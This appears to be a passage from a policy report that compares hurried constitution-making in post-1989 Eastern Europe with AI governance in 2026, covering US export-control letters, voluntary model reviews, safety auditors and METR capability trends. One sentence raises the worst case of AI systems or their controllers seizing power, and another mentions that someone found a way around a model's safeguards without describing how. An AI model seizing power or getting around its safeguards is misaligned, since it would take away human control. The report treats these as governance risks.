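Later research has looked more at who took part. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last when the drafting is inclusive and the text is detailed and fairly easy to amend. Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi studied 138 constitutions from 1974 to 2011 in *When Talk Trumps Text* (2015). Democracy improved after 62 of them and got worse or stayed the same after 70. It was more likely to improve where citizens had taken part, and participation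 in the drafting mattered much more than a vote on the finished text.

Wide participation takes time to organise, so drafting time may matter indirectly. But a longer process doesn't guarantee participation, and an inclusive one may fail to produce a new constitution, as Hungary's did in the 1990s. Governments that consult their citizens may be more democratic to begin with, which would make consultation look more effective than it is.

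The post-1989 constitutions don't suggest that slow drafting makes a constitution last longer. Slovakia adopted its constitution three months after the June 1992 election, and the Czechs adopted theirs after six. Bulgaria's assembly took thirteen months from its election and Romania's about eighteen, while Poland took seven and a half years from the end of the Communist monopoly on power. All five constitutions are still in force, and even the youngest, Poland's, has lasted 29 years, much longer than national constitutions typically last. Hungary's Fundamental Law, which parliament passed in five weeks, has been in force for almost fifteen years, but work on its replacement has begun.

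## What the comparison suggests about rapid AI development

People who expect artificial intelligence to advance very quickly worry, as the negotiators of 1989 did, about having to make lasting rules in too little time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, while institutions kept to their usual pace. The comparison with 1989 is this report's own. It fits some recent AI policy quite well, but several things that helped Eastern Europe have no equivalent in AI.

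### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the single decade after 1925. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and thirty newly independent states would have appeared, with constitutions, within a year. The Cuban missile crisis would have been over in 31 hours. People would still have thought and talked at their normal speed, and many institutions would have kept their fixed schedules. If people had sped up tenfold too, history would have taken the same course, only sooner. Without that speedup, the decade would have been more like a century of normal length in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

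The forecast depends on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the two totals are about the same size, AI's growth rate largely determines how fast their sum grows. Progress would still be slower in fields that need long or expensive experiments.

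Better AI could help with some of the decisions that follow, so those can wait. Others can't wait, including, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, agreements to share power after AI overtakes people. Like Hungary's two-thirds rules, such agreements would be much easier to reach before anyone knew who would win.

### Export law as a switch

The best cases so far come from the United States, where within a few months in 2026 the government went from promising not to license AI models to deciding in practice who could use some of them.

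| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order asking developers to let the government examine their most advanced models early |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request |
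| 1 July | Anthropic's two models return |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes its framework for early reviews but does not publish it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on safety controls |
| 3 December | The White House announces the first deadlines under the accord |

The clearest example of improvising with existing law is the letter that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, received on 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the Commerce Department was most likely relying on its export regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter without asking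 for public comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

The regulations fit a model's weights reasonably well, since the weights are the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. But ordinary users never receive the weights. They send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, and export law had not traditionally covered this kind of remote use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to it.

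The government said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses that other public models could find too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger.

This closely matches Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which both kept inherited rules without knowing how they would work in a real dispute. Haste explains the American case less well, since the government lacked a purpose-made law partly because it had not wanted one. The order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and Congress already had a bill before it that would require testing before release.

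The government got the models withdrawn within hours of sending its letter, but it had no agreed way to decide whether they should be withdrawn. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* instead presents the episode as evidence that AI is advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern it.

### A voluntary review with no end date

The order of 2 June asks developers of "covered frontier models" to give the government 30 days with a new model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left the definition of "covered frontier models" to the agencies, with a deadline of 1 August, and provided no new money for the work.

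This provisional arrangement could last. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the order doesn't specify how long the partners' "early" access should continue or when anyone else gets the model, so that access could go on indefinitely. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary review became compulsory in practice after the letter to Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

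The Center for American Progress is a think tank strongly opposed to Trump, and *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official may be right about the formal position, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, was kinder to the original order, which she thought provided the basis for a workable system. She thought its main fault was not making participation mandatory.

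So far, the order only weakly resembles Hungary's interim constitution. It is only six months old, and earlier American AI rules have tended to disappear quickly. President Biden's order of October 2023 lasted less than fifteen months before Trump rescinded it, although the Congressional Research Service finds similar tasks in the new order. Hungary's text survived because the parties could not agree on a replacement, whereas a president can cancel an executive order without anyone's agreement. An unwritten habit of asking permission might last longer because there is no text to repeal.

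### Auditors before standards

The accord of 29 September is the nearest thing to a ready-made template. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. American law has required much the same for listed companies' accounts since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, though the resemblance does not show that anyone copied those rules.

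*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, gives the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December. By the end of the year, each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

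East Germany imported working courts along with its constitution, so it is only a loose match for the AI labs' plan to hire auditors. A financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting standards that the company did not write, but the AI auditors may start work a month before the labs have even their own minimum standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

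Export controls are also a template that Washington developed for chips and then applied to models. An article in Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", because the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. It reports that Chinese models accounted for under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024, and for about 61 percent of usage among the top models there in 2026. Usage on one platform may reflect low prices as much as ability, and the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. The warning about borrowed rules is still sound, because a country can copy a policy's mistakes along with the policy.

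### Who was in the room

The order of 2 June directed the Treasury and other agencies to design the review framework "with AI developers" and, as Just Security observes, named no other group. The administration had reportedly planned to ask for 90 days with each model but cut this to 30 to win over the industry. The order also gave no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and within a day a large law firm was urging companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being chosen.

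This looks like an advantage for those who were already organised, which matches the Eastern European pattern fairly closely. However, Romania, Bulgaria and Anthropic's experience suggest that control of the government matters more than organisation. Anthropic was as well organised as its rivals, but it was in a legal fight with the Pentagon and lost its two best models for nearly three weeks. Just Security also attributes the arrangement to the administration's usual reliance on executive discretion and deals with favoured firms. If that is right, slower AI progress would not have made the process much more open.

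Kadivar found that long mobilisation helps new democracies last, which suggests that other groups should organise before the main decisions are made. This is only suggestive, because he studied mass movements against dictatorships, which have little in common with a consumer group or a university department that wants a say in AI policy. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue for starting early, though for different reasons. They want people to begin designing institutions now for subjects that have hardly any, such as the rights of digital minds.

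### What Eastern Europe had and AI lacks

In 1989 most people in Eastern Europe wanted free elections and Western living standards, and they could see working examples of both across the border in Austria and West Germany. Even a hurried negotiator in Budapest could copy the German constitutional court. There is no tested equivalent for AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them, because no country has ever governed such systems. There is also no agreement on whether anyone should build them.

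Soviet restraint, and later the prospect of EU membership, also helped steady the transitions in Eastern Europe. The leading powers in AI, by contrast, are competitors. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and relies on developers to cooperate, which Chinese labs have no reason to do.

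Eastern Europeans could also correct many of their mistakes. Hungary is now replacing a constitution that one party wrote for itself in 2011. Burned files and stolen factories were harder to recover. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring many more decisions that are hard to reverse. In the worst case, AI systems or whoever controls them would take power, and nobody else would be able to correct anything. LawAI, a legal research institute, announced an essay arguing that governments should make radical efforts to keep their options open before AI reaches that stage.

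The chance to correct mistakes matters to any step-by-step plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants transparency laws first and stricter rules once there is evidence of what they should contain, partly because bad laws are hard to undo. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei also expects powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves hardly any time for a second step. The objection is strong if his forecast is right, but if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, his plan looks much like ordinary good lawmaking.

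The biggest difference is that AI may keep changing after any settlement. Once the communist parties had lost power, what the new constitutions had to govern stayed fairly stable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured AI progress for METR, a non-profit that tests models. They used the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if a model can complete it half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches 27 hours for the best public models, on new and harder tasks. It is doubling about every 3.6 months.

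If the trend continued for 16 months, the average time Ginsburg and colleagues found for writing a constitution, the time horizon would double about 4.4 times, so models could handle tasks about 22 times as long as at the start of drafting. Over the median drafting time of ten months, the tasks would become about seven times as long. Rules that depend on what models can do at the time of writing would soon be outdated, so procedures for revising them would matter more than the first version.

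People decide how fast to develop AI, whereas nobody in Prague could decide how quickly the regime would fall, and this difference gives grounds for hope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is very pessimistic about where the technology is heading but points out that the labs could stop or governments could stop them. Competition makes this difficult, but an agreement about AI could include limits on the speed of development, which no round table could have imposed on the crowds.

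### Do capabilities or institutions set the pace?

The analogy would matter less if AI changed society only as fast as organisations could absorb it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, hold roughly this view. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They regard existing institutions as stabilising but in need of serious reform.

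They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended work. METR's results support this view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

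The strongest evidence on the other side comes from inside Anthropic. METR examined the company's research in October and concluded, in Mowshowitz's summary, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up was probably due to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

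Both sides agree that institutions are slow, but they disagree about whether AI's effects have to wait for them. The effects probably do in some fields and not in others. A new drug has to pass through regulators and hospitals before it helps or harms many people, but a model that can break into computers can be misused without anyone's approval. Mythos changed American policy within two months of its announcement. Kapoor and colleagues are therefore more convincing about AI's benefits than about its misuse. But they do not rely on slow adoption to keep people safe. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence and want to make it central. Building it also takes time, so even on their view there is a strong case for starting before the next emergency.
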